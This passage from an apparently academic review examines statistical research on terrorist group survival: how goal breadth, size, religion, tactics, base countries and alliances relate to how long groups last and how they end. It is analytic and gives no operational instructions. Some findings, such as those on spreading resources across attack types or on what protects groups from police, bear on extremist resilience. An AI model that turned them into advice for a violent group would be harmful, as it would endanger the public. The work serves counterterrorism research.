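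Another result hints that sorting plays a part. Gaibulloev and Sandler ran one of their models with and without a random term for each group. Most of the estimated effects were larger with the term, and the effect of group size was about a fifth larger. Effects usually grow like this when groups differ in ways the data don't record. But the model tracks calendar decades instead of group age, so it can't show how much of the fall in the hazard those differences explain.

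The estimates by Blomberg and colleagues are the other hint that sorting causes part of the fall. If it does, controlling for differences between groups should raise p, and p does rise. For all groups from 1968 to 2007, it is 0.96 to 0.98 with some of the controls and 1.03 with all of them. For repeat attackers, it rises from 1.25 to 1.28 with some of the controls to 1.36 with all of them. But the evidence is weak, because the full model covers fewer observations and one of its controls is the number of attacks, which may itself depend on how long a group survives.

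The best evidence that groups get tougher with age comes from Clauset and Gleditsch, who attribute the rising pace of attacks to a feedback loop in which attacks help a group grow and growth leads to more attacks. This growth would plausibly make a group harder to destroy, though more frequent attacks may also draw more police attention.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Better records of how groups begin would help most in explaining why the hazard falls with age. With data on each group's founding membership, money, leaders' experience and links to older organizations, researchers could compare groups that started out alike. Among those groups, the hazard should be nearly flat if sorting explains the decline, but should still fall if groups toughen with age. Existing data are poorly suited to this comparison. Noe's only measure of size was each group's peak membership, which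 is partly a result of survival, and Noe left it out of the models.

Yearly records of membership and funding would show whether groups grow stronger as they age, and whether their risk of ending falls as they do. The records would have to include groups that failed quickly. *Patterns of Onset and Decline among Terrorist Organizations* traces how attacks build up and die away in 557 organizations, but it covers only those active for at least 365 days, which leaves out most of the fragile groups.

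Researchers could also follow people from one group to the next. If some founders' groups repeatedly collapsed within months while other founders' groups lasted, fixed differences between founders would be a likely cause. A practical first step would be to trace where members of the splintered groups in Jones and Libicki's data went.

A further test compares groups that faced a harsh first year with groups that faced a mild one. Suppose a crackdown raises the first-year hazard of the fragile groups in the example from 0.8 to 0.95, leaves the durable groups unaffected, and then stops. Only 3 fragile groups and 36 durable ones reach the second year, and their pooled hazard that year is 15 percent, compared with 27.5 percent without the crackdown. If all groups were identical and became more durable only with age, the second-year hazard would be 27.5 percent in both cases. The test works only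 if the crackdown stops after the first year, because continued pressure would keep the second-year hazard high and hide the effect.

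## How the breadth of a group's aims affects its survival

A group usually announces its aims before anyone knows how long it will last. A group that wants one policy reversed may get its way or lose interest within months, while the members of one that wants to remake society may never feel they can stop. Most of the evidence on whether the breadth of a group's aims affects its survival comes from Jones and Libicki, who recorded the goals of all 648 groups in their data and how each group ended.

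### A six-step scale of goals

Jones and Libicki judged each group's goals from its statements and actions, then ranked the goals by how hard they would be for a government to accommodate.

| Score | Goal | What the group wants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Status quo | To defend an existing regime or border against groups that want change | Loyalist Volunteer Force, Northern Ireland |
| 1 | Policy change | To reverse or protest a particular policy | Animal Liberation Front |
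| 2 | Territorial change | A new state, autonomy, or union with another state | ETA |
| 3 | Regime change | To replace a government or end colonial rule | Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), El Salvador |
| 4 | Empire | To overthrow several governments and rule their countries as one | Al-Qaida |
| 5 | Social revolution | To change a society's norms and culture | Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo |

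They coded ideology separately, as left-wing, right-wing, nationalist or religious, and classified mixed groups by their main motive. Hamas, for example, counts as nationalist because its main objective is the liberation of Palestine. They measured size by a group's peak number of core members, in four bands: under 100, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 9,999, and 10,000 or more.

Some of the goal codes are debatable. The African National Congress, which fought to end white minority rule in South Africa, has a score of only 1, for policy change. The Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front in Chile appears twice, as a regime-change group that won in 1989 and as a policy-change group that police broke up in 1994. The coders also knew how each group had ended, which may have inclined them to see modest aims in groups that later settled.

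### How the groups ended

Jones and Libicki count 268 groups that had ended by 2006, excluding 136 that splintered. Of the 268, 114 (43 percent) entered politics, 107 (40 percent) were broken up by police and intelligence agencies, 27 (10 percent) won, and 20 (7 percent) were defeated by military force. The researchers recorded only the cause they judged most important for each group, although several usually contributed. Splintering accounts for 34 percent of all 404 endings, followed by politics at 28 percent and policing at 26 percent.

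Comparing narrow aims with broad ones partly means comparing small groups with large ones. About half of the largest groups wanted regime change. Almost 30 percent of groups with fewer than 100 members wanted only a policy change, compared with under 10 percent of larger groups. How groups ended also differed greatly by size. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Police were effective against groups below 1,000 members and almost never against larger ones.

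Only 32 percent of religious groups had ended, compared with 62 percent of all groups. Religious groups tended to be younger, with a median founding year of 1997 against 1988 for the rest, but the gap in survival remained when Jones and Libicki compared groups from the same decade. Of the 45 religious groups that had ended, 26 splintered, 13 were defeated by police and 3 by military force, 3 entered politics, and none won.

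### The bargaining argument

Jones and Libicki argue that narrow aims make a settlement more likely because the government has less to lose. A government gives up less by changing a policy than by handing over a province, and no government will agree to its own abolition. If a group's demands are modest, there may be a compromise that both sides prefer to more fighting. They conclude that al-Qaida, which wants a caliphate across many countries, will never reach a settlement with the governments it is trying to overthrow.

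Jones and Libicki's examples of successful settlements include the Irish Republican Army, which ended its campaign after the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, and the FMLN, which began to disarm after a peace accord in 1992. The FMLN had lost much of its outside support when the Soviet Union collapsed. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in parliament two years later. The April 19 Movement in Colombia settled in 1989 and helped to draft a new constitution. Jones and Libicki write that all four had aims narrow enough for a deal, but in their data they classify the FMLN and the April 19 Movement as seeking regime change, the fourth step of six.

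A simple calculation suggests that broad aims alone shouldn't prevent a deal. Suppose a group demands something worth 100 to both sides and has a 10 percent chance of winning it by force, and each side loses 5 if the fighting continues. The group can expect to gain 10 − 5 = 5 from fighting, and the government can expect to lose 10 + 5 = 15. Any concession worth between 5 and 15 leaves both better off. If the demand is worth only 20, the group can expect to lose 3 by fighting and the government can expect to lose 7. The government can then settle with a smaller concession, but the range of acceptable deals is no narrower for the broad demand than for the modest one.

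A demand that can't be divided can rule out a deal. Jones and Libicki also make this point, drawing on Paul Pillar's work on how wars end through negotiation. A government can offer rebels a tenth of the seats in parliament or reform of the police, which is roughly how a group seeking regime change gets part of what it wants. It is hard to see how a government could grant part of a caliphate. Broad aims are often indivisible, but breadth and indivisibility are different properties, and the six-step scale measures only breadth.

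### Two opposite claims about nonviolence

Groups can also give up violence without an agreement, which Jones and Libicki call a transition to civic action. In the 1980s Italy offered shorter sentences to terrorists who left their groups and informed on them, and 389 had accepted by 1989. Other groups carried out bombings in protest and then went back to ordinary activism. The Peace Conquerors, for example, attacked targets in western Europe and Australia in the 1980s over environmental policy.

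The study contradicts itself in explaining this route. It states twice that narrower goals are harder for terrorists to achieve, which makes groups with narrow goals more willing to turn to nonviolence. Two pages later, it states that broader goals are harder to achieve, and that groups with broad goals are therefore more willing to turn to nonviolence.

The claim that narrow goals are harder to achieve also conflicts with the study's findings on victory. Jones and Libicki report that the groups that won usually had narrow aims, and that no group seeking empire or social revolution won. The later claim is right about difficulty, but its conclusion contradicts the rest of the chapter, and the examples that follow it are all groups with narrow aims, including the Peace Conquerors. "Broader" may be a slip for "narrower".

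The same passage supports a consistent version of the argument. Jones and Libicki write there that nonviolence offers small groups with narrow goals greater benefits and fewer drawbacks. People who want a policy changed can march, lobby or vote, and may do better that way than by operating underground. People who want to abolish the state have fewer legal ways to pursue that goal. This version requires only that narrow goals be easier to pursue by other means, not that they be harder to achieve through terrorism.

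### Goals and endings in the group list

The study's main evidence that broad aims prevent political endings is a bar chart of how many groups with each goal entered politics. Because the chart shows counts rather than shares, a common goal can have a tall bar even if only a small share of the groups that held it entered politics. Jones and Libicki also count regime change as a narrow goal when they describe the chart, so four of the six goals count as narrow.

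Their appendix lists every group with its goal and ending. The table below is calculated from the first 467 groups in alphabetical order, or 72 percent of the list. The last four columns are percentages of the groups that had ended.

| Goal | Still active in 2006 | Politics | Police or military force | Splintering | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 17% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Policy change | 22% | 43% | 24% | 28% | 5% |
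| Territorial change | 55% | 19% | 27% | 44% | 10% |
| Regime change | 41% | 22% | 36% | 36% | 7% |
| Empire | 59% | 0% | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Social revolution | 21% | 24% | 43% | 33% | 0% |

(The status quo row covers only 12 groups and the empire row 17. The rest of the alphabet includes many names that begin with "Revolutionary", so the full list may give somewhat different percentages.)

Groups with the two narrowest goals entered politics much more often than the others, as the bargaining argument predicts. But the share that entered politics did not fall steadily as goals broadened beyond policy change, since groups that wanted a social revolution did so about as often as those that wanted territory or a new regime. Of the groups that wanted an empire, seven had ended, and none of them entered politics. However, all 17 groups in the table that wanted an empire are religious, so the effect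 of their goal can't be separated from the effect of their religion.

Groups with one of the four "narrow" goals account for 70 of the 80 political endings in this part of the list, or 88 percent. But they also make up 85 percent of the groups, so their high share of political endings is only weak support for the argument.

Many of these political endings involved no observable bargaining. Of the 32 policy-change groups that entered politics, 22 are listed as active in only one year. One of them, Freedom for Mumia Abu-Jamal, named after an American prisoner, was active in Switzerland in 1999. Its members presumably made their protest and stopped. Only 3 of the 20 regime-change groups that entered politics were active for a single year. The rest include the FMLN, Nepal's Maoists and the Angolan rebel army UNITA, which fought for 36 years. The groups that negotiated an end to a long war therefore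 often had fairly broad aims.

Jones and Libicki define an insurgency as a conflict with more than 1,000 deaths in which a group tries to overthrow the government or secede. Nearly half of the insurgent groups that ended did so through a settlement, although none of them was fighting only to change a policy.

A later study also suggests that other traits matter more than breadth. In *A Peaceful End?*, a master's thesis on 112 groups, Berry (2020) tested whether breadth of goals and other traits predict a negotiated ending. Berry reports strong evidence for only two traits, group size and having a nonviolent political affiliate, such as a party. An affiliate gives the government someone to talk to, though groups that already lean toward negotiation may also be more likely to set one up.

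### The regression on goals

Jones and Libicki report no correlation between the breadth of a group's goals and how long it lasted. But their regression predicts a "success" score that combines the group's age with its outcome. The score starts with the square root of the group's age in years. If the group was still active in 2006, they doubled that number, up to a maximum of 10. They added 10 points for victory and 2 for entering politics or splintering. A group that police broke up after 16 years scores 4, and one still active after 16 years scores 8. A group that won after one year scores 11, more than any surviving group can.

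In the model with all the predictors, each step up the scale of goals lowers the score by 0.13 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.36 to 0.10, p = 0.26), so the data are consistent with no effect. Peak size is by far the strongest predictor (p < 0.0001). Contrary to the study's statement that only size mattered, nationalist and religious ideology are also significant (p = 0.006 and 0.011). Income, political freedom and left-wing ideology are not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

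This result is weak evidence that breadth has no effect on survival, because a group's score rises both for staying active and for entering politics. If broad aims keep a group out of politics and so keep it fighting for longer, the two effects on its score can cancel out. The model also fits the same effect for every step up the breadth scale, so it would largely miss the pattern in the group list, where survival is highest in the middle of the scale and low at both ends.

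### Separate models for each way out

In 2014 Gaibulloev and Sandler dealt with the first problem by modeling each kind of ending separately, using their 586 groups from 1970 to 2007. In any year an active group could be defeated by police or military force, splinter, or end through politics or victory. They combined politics and victory because both bring a group into the established political order. By 2007, force had ended 19 percent of the groups, 22 percent had splintered, 23 percent had ended through politics or victory, and 36 percent were still active.

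They used a multinomial logit model, which gives each ending its own equation:

P(j) = exp(a_j) / (1 + exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + exp(a_3))

Here P(j) is the chance that a group comes to ending j in a given year, and a_j is the sum of the effects of the group's age, traits and base country on that ending. The 1 in the denominator stands for surviving the year. Each trait has a separate effect on each of the three endings, so the model can capture a trait that makes a settlement less likely without making defeat more likely.

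Gaibulloev and Sandler treated regime change, empire and social revolution as a single category of goals. Groups with these goals were about one percentage point less likely each year to end through politics or victory than groups defending the status quo. The difference was about the same for groups that wanted territory. Groups that wanted a policy change did not differ significantly from the status quo groups. No goal had a significant effect on the chance of defeat or splintering.

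A difference of one percentage point a year can add years to a group's expected life. A group with a constant 6 percent chance of ending each year lasts about 17 years on average (1/0.06). If its chance of ending through politics falls by one point and nothing else changes, it lasts about 20. The gain would be smaller for a group that police are likely to catch in its first year or two, because few such groups survive long enough to be offered a deal.

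The estimate isn't very robust. When Gaibulloev and Sandler used the previous year's values for traits that change over time, the effect of the broad category on political endings was no longer significant. When they split the sample by founding date, broad or territorial aims were associated with longer survival for groups founded before 1990, but they found no significant effect for later groups in their main models. The comparison also depends on the very few status quo groups. Their results show no detectable effect of goals on whether groups end by force or splintering, which doesn't support their conclusion that groups with broad or territorial aims are unlikely to end in those ways.

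This evidence best supports the view that broad aims mainly remove one of the ways a group can end, and that any longer survival is a side effect. The clearest difference in survival is between groups that want a policy changed and groups that want territory or power, and part of that difference arises because so many policy-change groups were one-off protests. Broad aims don't protect a group from the police or from internal disputes. Of the 53 groups in the table that wanted a social revolution, 42 had ended by 2006, and 32 of those had splintered or been defeated by police or military force.

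## Group size, religion and tactics as predictors of survival

Jones and Libicki found that a group's peak size predicted its fate far better than its goals did, and most later research also links size to survival. Phillips reviewed ten regression studies of terrorist groups worldwide, choosing only studies that controlled for traits of both the groups and the countries involved. Larger groups lasted longer in six of the seven studies that measured size. The results on religion are mixed, and democracy is not consistently linked to survival.

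### Ten studies compared

Among the ten studies, Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer wrote one on transnational attacks. Gaibulloev and Sandler wrote two, *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations* (2013) and a 2014 study of how groups end. The economists Blomberg, Gaibulloev and Sandler wrote *Terrorist group survival* (2011) together. Carter wrote on state sponsorship, Price on the removal of leaders, Daxecker and Hess on repression, and Young and Dugan on competition between groups. Phillips wrote the other two, on alliances and rivalries.

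In the table, + means that groups with more of the trait lasted longer, − means they ended sooner, and 0 means no statistically significant link. A blank means the trait was not included in the study.

| Study | Group size | Religious aims | Country's population | Country's wealth | Democracy | Ethnic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer, 2010 | | | + | + | mixed | 0 |
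| Blomberg and colleagues, 2011 | + | + | mostly 0 | + or 0 | + or 0 | not a straight line |
| Carter, 2012 | | + or 0 | | − | 0 | |
| Price, 2012 | 0 | 0 | | − | 0 | |
| Daxecker and Hess, 2013 | + | mostly 0 | + | 0 | 0 | |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2013 | + | + | + or 0 | mostly 0 | + or 0 | mostly 0 |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2014 | + | mixed | + or 0 | mostly 0 | mostly 0 | mostly 0 |
| Young and Dugan, 2014 | | | + or 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
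| Phillips, 2014 | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | |
| Phillips, 2015 | + | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | |

The studies aren't independent, so six out of seven is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be. Gaibulloev and Sandler co-wrote three of the six, all using Jones and Libicki's data on group size, and Phillips wrote two more.

Price's study is the exception, more likely because of the groups in its sample or the other traits in its model than because of how it measured size. Phillips notes that Price used the logarithms of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members, where other researchers used a scale from 0 to 3. But those logarithms are evenly spaced, as are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so switching scales cannot change whether a result is significant.

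Religious groups consistently survived longer in two of the eight studies that tested religion. Both studies are by Gaibulloev and Sandler and use Jones and Libicki's ideology labels. Of the other six, two had mixed results and four found little or no link between religion and survival.

Among the country traits, only a large population has much support as a predictor of survival, with a clear positive link in four of eight studies. The usual explanation is that members can hide more easily among more people. The results on wealth contradict each other, perhaps partly because researchers measured different countries. Studies by Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer; Carter; and Young and Dugan used the countries that groups attacked, and all found an effect, though not in the same direction. The studies by Gaibulloev and Sandler used the countries where groups had their bases and found little. Democracy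 does not have much support as a predictor of survival, but Phillips points out that it features prominently in explanations of why some countries suffer more terrorism, so the causes of terrorism and of a group's survival may differ.

### The yearly model of 586 groups

Gaibulloev and Sandler's 2013 study uses a logit model to estimate the chance that a group ends in a given year:

P(end) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·x + θ)))

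Here β·x is again the combined effect of the traits of the group and its base country, and θ is the effect of time. In some versions θ depends on the group's age, and in others on the decade. The sample contains 371 endings in 5,820 group-years, so the average chance of a group ending in a given year was about 6.4 percent.

The next table gives the main effects in percentage points of yearly risk. The last three columns show whether each result stayed statistically significant when Gaibulloev and Sandler used the previous year's values for traits that change over time, when they used only data from 1998–2007, and when they dropped the 131 groups that won or entered politics.

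| Difference | Change in yearly risk | Previous year's values | 1998–2007 | Without the 131 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more members | −0.1 to −0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Left-wing or nationalist instead of religious | +2 to +3 | yes | some models | yes |
| Right-wing instead of religious | +4 to +6 | yes | some models | yes |
| One more base country | about −1 | yes | some models | no |
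| More varied attacks (one standard deviation) | −0.5 | no | no | not reported |
| Ten more casualties per attack | +0.03 | no | no | not reported |
| One point more democratic on a scale from −10 to +10 | −0.1, in two of four models | yes | some models | no |
| Military spending higher by 1 percent of GDP | −0.9 | no | yes | reversed |

(The models with the previous year's values also add geography. Groups in countries with more tropical land lasted longer, and those in landlocked countries usually ended sooner. Only the tropical result survived when the 131 groups were left out.)

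A table that shows only whether each result is significant can mislead, because a result may lose significance just because the sample is smaller. That seems to have happened with ideology. In the model with regions and a smooth effect of age, the coefficient for left-wing groups is 0.43 for the whole period and 0.41 for 1998–2007, and for nationalist groups it is 0.52 and 0.50. The estimates are nearly the same, but the later ones are much less precise because they are based on only about a third as many observations.

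Group size, by contrast, stays significant in every version, but its coefficient in the same model falls by about half, from −0.39 to −0.18. Part of the fall may occur because the model for the later years also includes the share of attacks that are transnational. Still, the direction of the effect of size is much better established than its strength.

### What ten times as many members would mean

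Ten percent more members lowers a group's yearly risk of ending by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, but groups differ in size by far more than 10 percent. The model uses the logarithm of size, so a tenfold difference counts as about 24 successive increases of 10 percent and lowers the yearly risk by roughly 3 to 4 points.

Even that is only an approximation, because the curve flattens as the risk nears zero. In the logit model, each tenfold step in size multiplies the odds of ending by the same amount, which is about 0.41 in the simplest version. If a group with 100 members faces the average risk of 6.4 percent, the model implies the following for otherwise identical groups:

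| Peak members | Yearly risk of ending | Average life at that constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.3% | 7 years |
| 100 | 6.4% | 16 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 37 years |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 88 years |

In the last row, the formula extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only 38 years. It also assumes that going from 10 members to 100 helps as much, in proportion, as going from 1,000 to 10,000, which Gaibulloev and Sandler didn't test. The estimate is also unstable. A tenfold difference in size cuts the odds of ending by 59 to 66 percent in the main models, but by only 32 to 48 percent when the models use the previous year's values or cover only 1998–2007.

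The tenfold comparison is closer to the raw data than the ten percent one. Each of Jones and Libicki's size bands starts at ten times the size of the one below, so groups with 100 and 900 members fall in the same band. Ten percent differences in size therefore don't appear in the data, and the published ten percent figure is an interpolation between bands.

Blomberg and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2011. They took attacks from the Global Terrorism Database instead of RAND and matched 367 groups to Jones and Libicki's records. One of their models predicts a group's lifespan directly, and its coefficients imply that having ten times as many members is associated with a median life 2.2 to 2.4 times as long. Gaibulloev and Sandler present their 2013 study as a robustness check on the 2011 study. It checks the results on attacks but adds little new evidence about size, because both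 samples come from the same list of 648 groups. At least 305 of the 367 groups must be in both samples, with the same recorded sizes.

Small groups can also last. Blomberg and colleagues list the 37 longest-lived groups in their data, all of which survived at least 32 years. Sixteen of them never reached 1,000 members, including the Japanese Red Army and the Animal Liberation Front, which never reached 100.

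### Whether size prolongs life or long life produces size

Large groups may last longer because they have more resources. Gaibulloev and Sandler argue that a large group can assign people with the right skills to each operation and plan better, and that successful attacks then bring in recruits and money. A large group can also survive more arrests, but this can't explain much of the difference in survival between groups with hundreds of members and groups with thousands. If each member had an independent 50 percent chance of arrest in a year, even a group of ten would lose everyone only about once in a thousand years. Small groups do collapse after arrests, presumably because one captured member leads the police to the rest. Groups with thousands of members probably last longer mainly because they have other advantages, such as territory, money and a sympathetic population.

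The main objection is that groups may grow large because they last longer, since the records give only each group's peak membership. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not find a suitable instrument, meaning something that affects a group's size but has no other effect on its survival.

Suppose, for example, that 100 groups start with 10 members each, grow to 100 members if they survive five years, and to 1,000 if they survive fifteen. Each year, every group has a 10 percent chance of ending, whatever its size.

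| Peak members | Groups | Years lived in total | Recorded yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 114 | 36% |
| 100 | 38 | 371 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 21 | 515 | 4% |

Size has no effect in this example, yet the recorded risk falls steeply as size increases, more so than in the real data. Controlling for age doesn't solve the problem. A group in its third year with a recorded peak of 1,000 can't end that year, because the recorded peak reflects later growth.

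The 2013 study contains a hint of this. The models that use the previous year's values have 569 fewer observations than the main ones, almost one per group, so they apparently leave out each group's first year. About a quarter of the groups ended in that year, before they had much chance to recruit. Without them, the coefficient for size falls by roughly 40 percent or more in comparable models. But it doesn't disappear, and Jones and Libicki found that police almost never break up groups with more than 1,000 members. Both results suggest that size gives some real protection.

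Yearly membership figures would largely settle whether size helps groups survive or groups grow because they survive, but researchers have very few of them. The dataset that extends to 2016 has a field for yearly size, but it is empty for more than 95 percent of group-years. Until better figures exist, Gaibulloev and Sandler's advice to act against new groups before they grow rests partly on the assumption that size helps groups survive.

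### Why religious groups might last longer

In the 2011 study by Blomberg and colleagues, religious groups lasted about six years longer than others with similar traits. The average group in the sample lasted 12 years. Left-wing and nationalist groups had a yearly risk of ending that was about two to four percentage points higher, and for right-wing groups it was six to eight points higher. Hou and colleagues, using data up to 2016, later found that religious groups were more resilient than others after 2001. Neither the 2011 study nor the 2013 one gives a reason in advance why religion should help, and Blomberg and colleagues call it an empirical question.

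One possible reason religious groups last longer is that they seldom leave terrorism for politics, so they have one fewer way to end. This can't be the whole explanation, because religious groups still lasted longer when Gaibulloev and Sandler excluded groups that won or entered politics, leaving only those that were still active or had ended through policing, military force or internal splits.

The advantage may instead come from the services some religious groups provide to their supporters. Tokdemir (2021), in *Reputation Building as a Strategy for Terror Group Survival*, objects that studies of religion overlook these services. Hamas, Hezbollah and the Taliban have invested in schools, health care or charities, which bring loyalty and recruits. If services explain the advantage, secular groups that provide them should last as long as religious ones, and religious groups that provide none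 should have no advantage. The Tamil Tigers, a nationalist group in Sri Lanka that provided services to Tamils, lasted for more than 30 years, which fits this explanation.

Sociologists offer a third explanation based on conceptual ambiguity, which means fitting several categories at once. Outsiders find such organizations harder to understand and trust. A group that calls itself leftist, Islamic and tribal may also attract recruits who want different things and later quarrel. Religious and ethnic groups may therefore last because their identity is clear, and a purely leftist group should benefit in the same way. Researchers can measure ambiguity from the labels that archives and news outlets give each group. A group with one label scores zero, and a group with several labels that rarely go together scores higher. Among 474 groups active between 1970 and 2016, those with higher scores were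 more likely to suffer defeat, split, merge or fade away, but no more likely to enter politics. Reverse causation is less of a worry here than with size, because long-lived groups attract more descriptions, which should give them more labels and make ambiguity look like an advantage.

Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, however. Ethno-nationalist groups in the same data were less likely to collapse even after the analysis took ambiguity into account.

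Part of the religious advantage seems to come from geography. Religious groups are common in the Middle East and South Asia, and groups in the Middle East tend to last longer whatever their beliefs. When Gaibulloev and Sandler added regions to their model, the gap between religious and other groups shrank by 20 to 35 percent, depending on the ideology. Regions are a crude control because they don't separate Iraq, where many of the newest religious groups formed, from quieter countries nearby.

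Religious groups are also younger than other groups, though their survival advantage remains in models that control for the decade. Since half of the religious groups on Jones and Libicki's list started in 1997 or later, the evidence mostly covers their survival in the first ten years.

Few religious groups in the data have had time to become very old. They make up 18 percent of the sample in the 2011 study by Blomberg and colleagues but only 4 of its 37 longest-lived groups. Two of the four are the Moro National Liberation Front in the Philippines and the Pattani United Liberation Organization in Thailand, separatist movements that another researcher might well classify as nationalist.

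### Bases and tactics

About 73 percent of the groups in the 2013 study had a base in only one country. Gaibulloev and Sandler argue that having more bases should help a group survive because it can recruit in more places and move people and weapons when one government cracks down. Fatah, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine and the Abu Nidal Organization all moved their main bases under pressure from hostile governments.

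These examples also suggest the same problem as with size. A group that survives for decades and moves several times will accumulate base countries, so the count may partly measure how long the group lasted. Also, if extra bases help groups escape the police, the effect should be clearest when the sample leaves out groups that won or entered politics, but it is no longer significant in that sample. The smaller number of endings may explain this, though the result still does not support the idea that extra bases help groups escape.

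For tactics, Blomberg and colleagues start from a formal model. A group divides its resources R among several kinds of attack to get the largest expected payoff:

maximize π₁(r₁)P₁ + π₂(r₂)P₂ + …, where r₁ + r₂ + … = R

Here rᵢ is the amount of resources the group spends on attacks of type i, πᵢ is their chance of success, and Pᵢ is the payoff if they succeed. In the full model, the chance of success also depends on the share of transnational attacks and on local conditions. Each extra unit of resources adds less to the chance of success than the one before, so a group usually does better by spreading its resources across attack types. Suppose the first unit spent on bombing adds 40 percentage points to its chance of success and the second adds 20, while the first unit spent on kidnapping adds 30. If the payoffs are equal, a group with two units should spend one on each.

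Blomberg and colleagues add that varied tactics make it harder for the authorities to know where to put their defenses. That is plausible, but their model does not include a government that chooses its defenses. It also has no equation for survival, and they assume that groups with larger payoffs last longer.

The evidence that using a variety of attack types helps groups survive is weak. Both studies measure variety as one minus the sum of the squared shares of each type of attack. A group whose attacks are half bombings and half kidnappings scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A group with only one attack in a year always scores 0, and a group with two can't score above 0.5, so a low score may just mean that a group was barely active. Groups close to collapse presumably attack less, which would make low variety look like a cause of their collapse. When Gaibulloev and Sandler used the previous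 year's variety instead, the estimated effect changed sign in three of four models and was not significant in any. The 2011 result also lost significance in this test.

Groups that carry out a larger share of their attacks across borders, or against foreigners, seem to end sooner. In the 2011 study, a share ten percentage points higher was associated with a median life about 1.2 years shorter. Gaibulloev and Sandler, covering 1998–2007, and Hou and colleagues, using a longer data set, also found that such groups ended sooner. The proposed reasons are that members risk capture when they cross borders, they stand out abroad, and foreign governments strike back.

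Some of the data don't fit this explanation. Gaibulloev and Sandler cite al-Qaida and Hezbollah as successful groups that concentrate on domestic attacks. But in the 2011 figures, 53 percent of al-Qaida's attacks and 51 percent of Hezbollah's were transnational, above the sample average of 44 percent. Across the 474 groups in the data, a larger transnational share was associated with entering politics, not with defeat or collapse. If capture and retaliation were the main reasons, we would expect the opposite pattern.

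### Surviving and succeeding

A trait that helps a group survive may not help it achieve its goals, but Phillips argues that survival is itself a form of effectiveness because a group has to exist before it can achieve anything else. In Jones and Libicki's data, the 27 groups that won had lasted 12 years on average, while the 378 that ended in other ways had lasted 7. Phillips also cites data on organizations that represent ethnic groups in the Middle East. Those that received concessions from the state were 33 years old on average, those that only negotiated were 30, and those that never negotiated were 22.

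These averages may only reflect the early collapse of many weak groups that never had a chance of winning, so they don't show that lasting longer makes a group more likely to win.

Tokdemir analyzed survival and success separately for 443 domestic groups that were active between 1980 and 2011 and had each carried out at least five attacks. A service score, from 0 to 3, gives a group one point each for providing public services, owning a television or radio channel, and having a political party or wing. A coercion score counts forced recruitment, the recruitment of children and forced funding. Each extra point was associated with a 50 percent lower risk of ending on the service score and a 60 percent lower risk on the coercion score.

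The results were different for success, which Tokdemir defines as winning or entering politics after the government made concessions. Each extra point for services, media and politics raised the chance of success by 27 percent, and Tokdemir concludes that groups seeking success should win over their supporters instead of coercing them. The model's listed controls include ideology and goals but not group size. Running schools or a television channel takes years and many members, so these scores may partly reflect the size and age of groups that were already doing well.

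## Alliances, rivals and state sponsors

A group that is short of recruits, weapons or money can sometimes get them from another organization. Almost half of all terrorist groups have cooperated with another one, according to Phillips. Researchers generally find that groups with allies last longer, and groups that fight other terrorist groups also seem to last longer. State sponsors can prolong or shorten a group's life, depending on what they provide.

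### What allies provide and what they cost

Phillips argues that help from allies saves a group from having to recruit and build everything itself. In June 2014, ten members of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan attacked Karachi's international airport. The Pakistani Taliban helped plan the attack and supplied a local support network. When Lashkar-e-Taiba wanted to attack Indian cities far from Kashmir, it worked with groups already there. Loyalist groups in Northern Ireland ordered weapons from abroad together, which was probably easier than each finding its own dealer.

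Terrorist groups learn from their allies. Suicide bombing spread partly through ties between groups, and FARC reportedly became more skilled at carrying out attacks after members of the Irish Republican Army arrived in Colombia. Groups with more allies tend to kill more people, and successful attacks can attract the recruits and donations that sustain a group.

Cooperation also carries risks. An informant in one group can tell the police about its partners, and a weaker partner may become dependent on a stronger one or compete with it. Peru's Shining Path avoided working with other groups. Bacon (2017), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, uses al-Qaida's experience to explain why groups in different conflicts find it hard to trust each other. No outside party can enforce their agreements, so each must rely on the other's reputation and the prospect of future dealings.

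Groups that are likely to last may find it easier to form alliances, which would make allies look more protective than they are. An alliance is worth less to partners that may soon collapse, so they have more reason to betray each other. Suppose an alliance gives each partner one unit of benefit a year while both survive. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of ending in any year, both survive the next year with a probability of 0.25, and the expected future benefit to each is 0.25 + 0.25² + … = 0.33 units. If each has a 10 percent chance of ending, it is about 4.3 units. A partner that could gain two units by betraying the other to the police would do so in the first case but not in the second.

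### How much longer allied groups last

Three of the ten global studies that Phillips reviewed measured alliances, and all three (one by Price and two by Phillips) linked them to longer survival. The main one, *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity* (Phillips 2014), used the data set of 633 groups active between 1987 and 2005. The link held after controlling for group size, motivation and country traits. It was strongest in more capable and less democratic states, where groups usually find it hardest to operate. The number of allies mattered more than who the allies were.

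Kahn (2025), in *No Time to Die*, estimates the effect for 1970 to 2016. Kahn started with the 760 groups in Hou and colleagues' data and combined several data sets to record which groups were allies in each year. Two groups count as allies if they attacked, planned or trained together, shared members, or if one gave the other money or weapons. Statements of support and pledges of allegiance don't count. Kahn dropped 108 groups that were missing from the main data set on alliances, which left 652.

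Most survival models treat groups as independent of one another. That can't be quite right for allies, because when one group ends, its partners lose an ally. Kahn's model follows alliances and endings together. It starts with the network recorded in one year and simulates small steps, each adding or removing one alliance, to get to the network recorded in the next year. This gives estimates of what makes two groups likely to ally. The model also estimates each group's hazard:

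hazard = baseline × exp(b × number of allies + effects of other traits)

When a group ends, it drops out of the network. Kahn fitted the model separately to three periods because fitting it over many years at once is hard. The intervals below come from the published standard errors.

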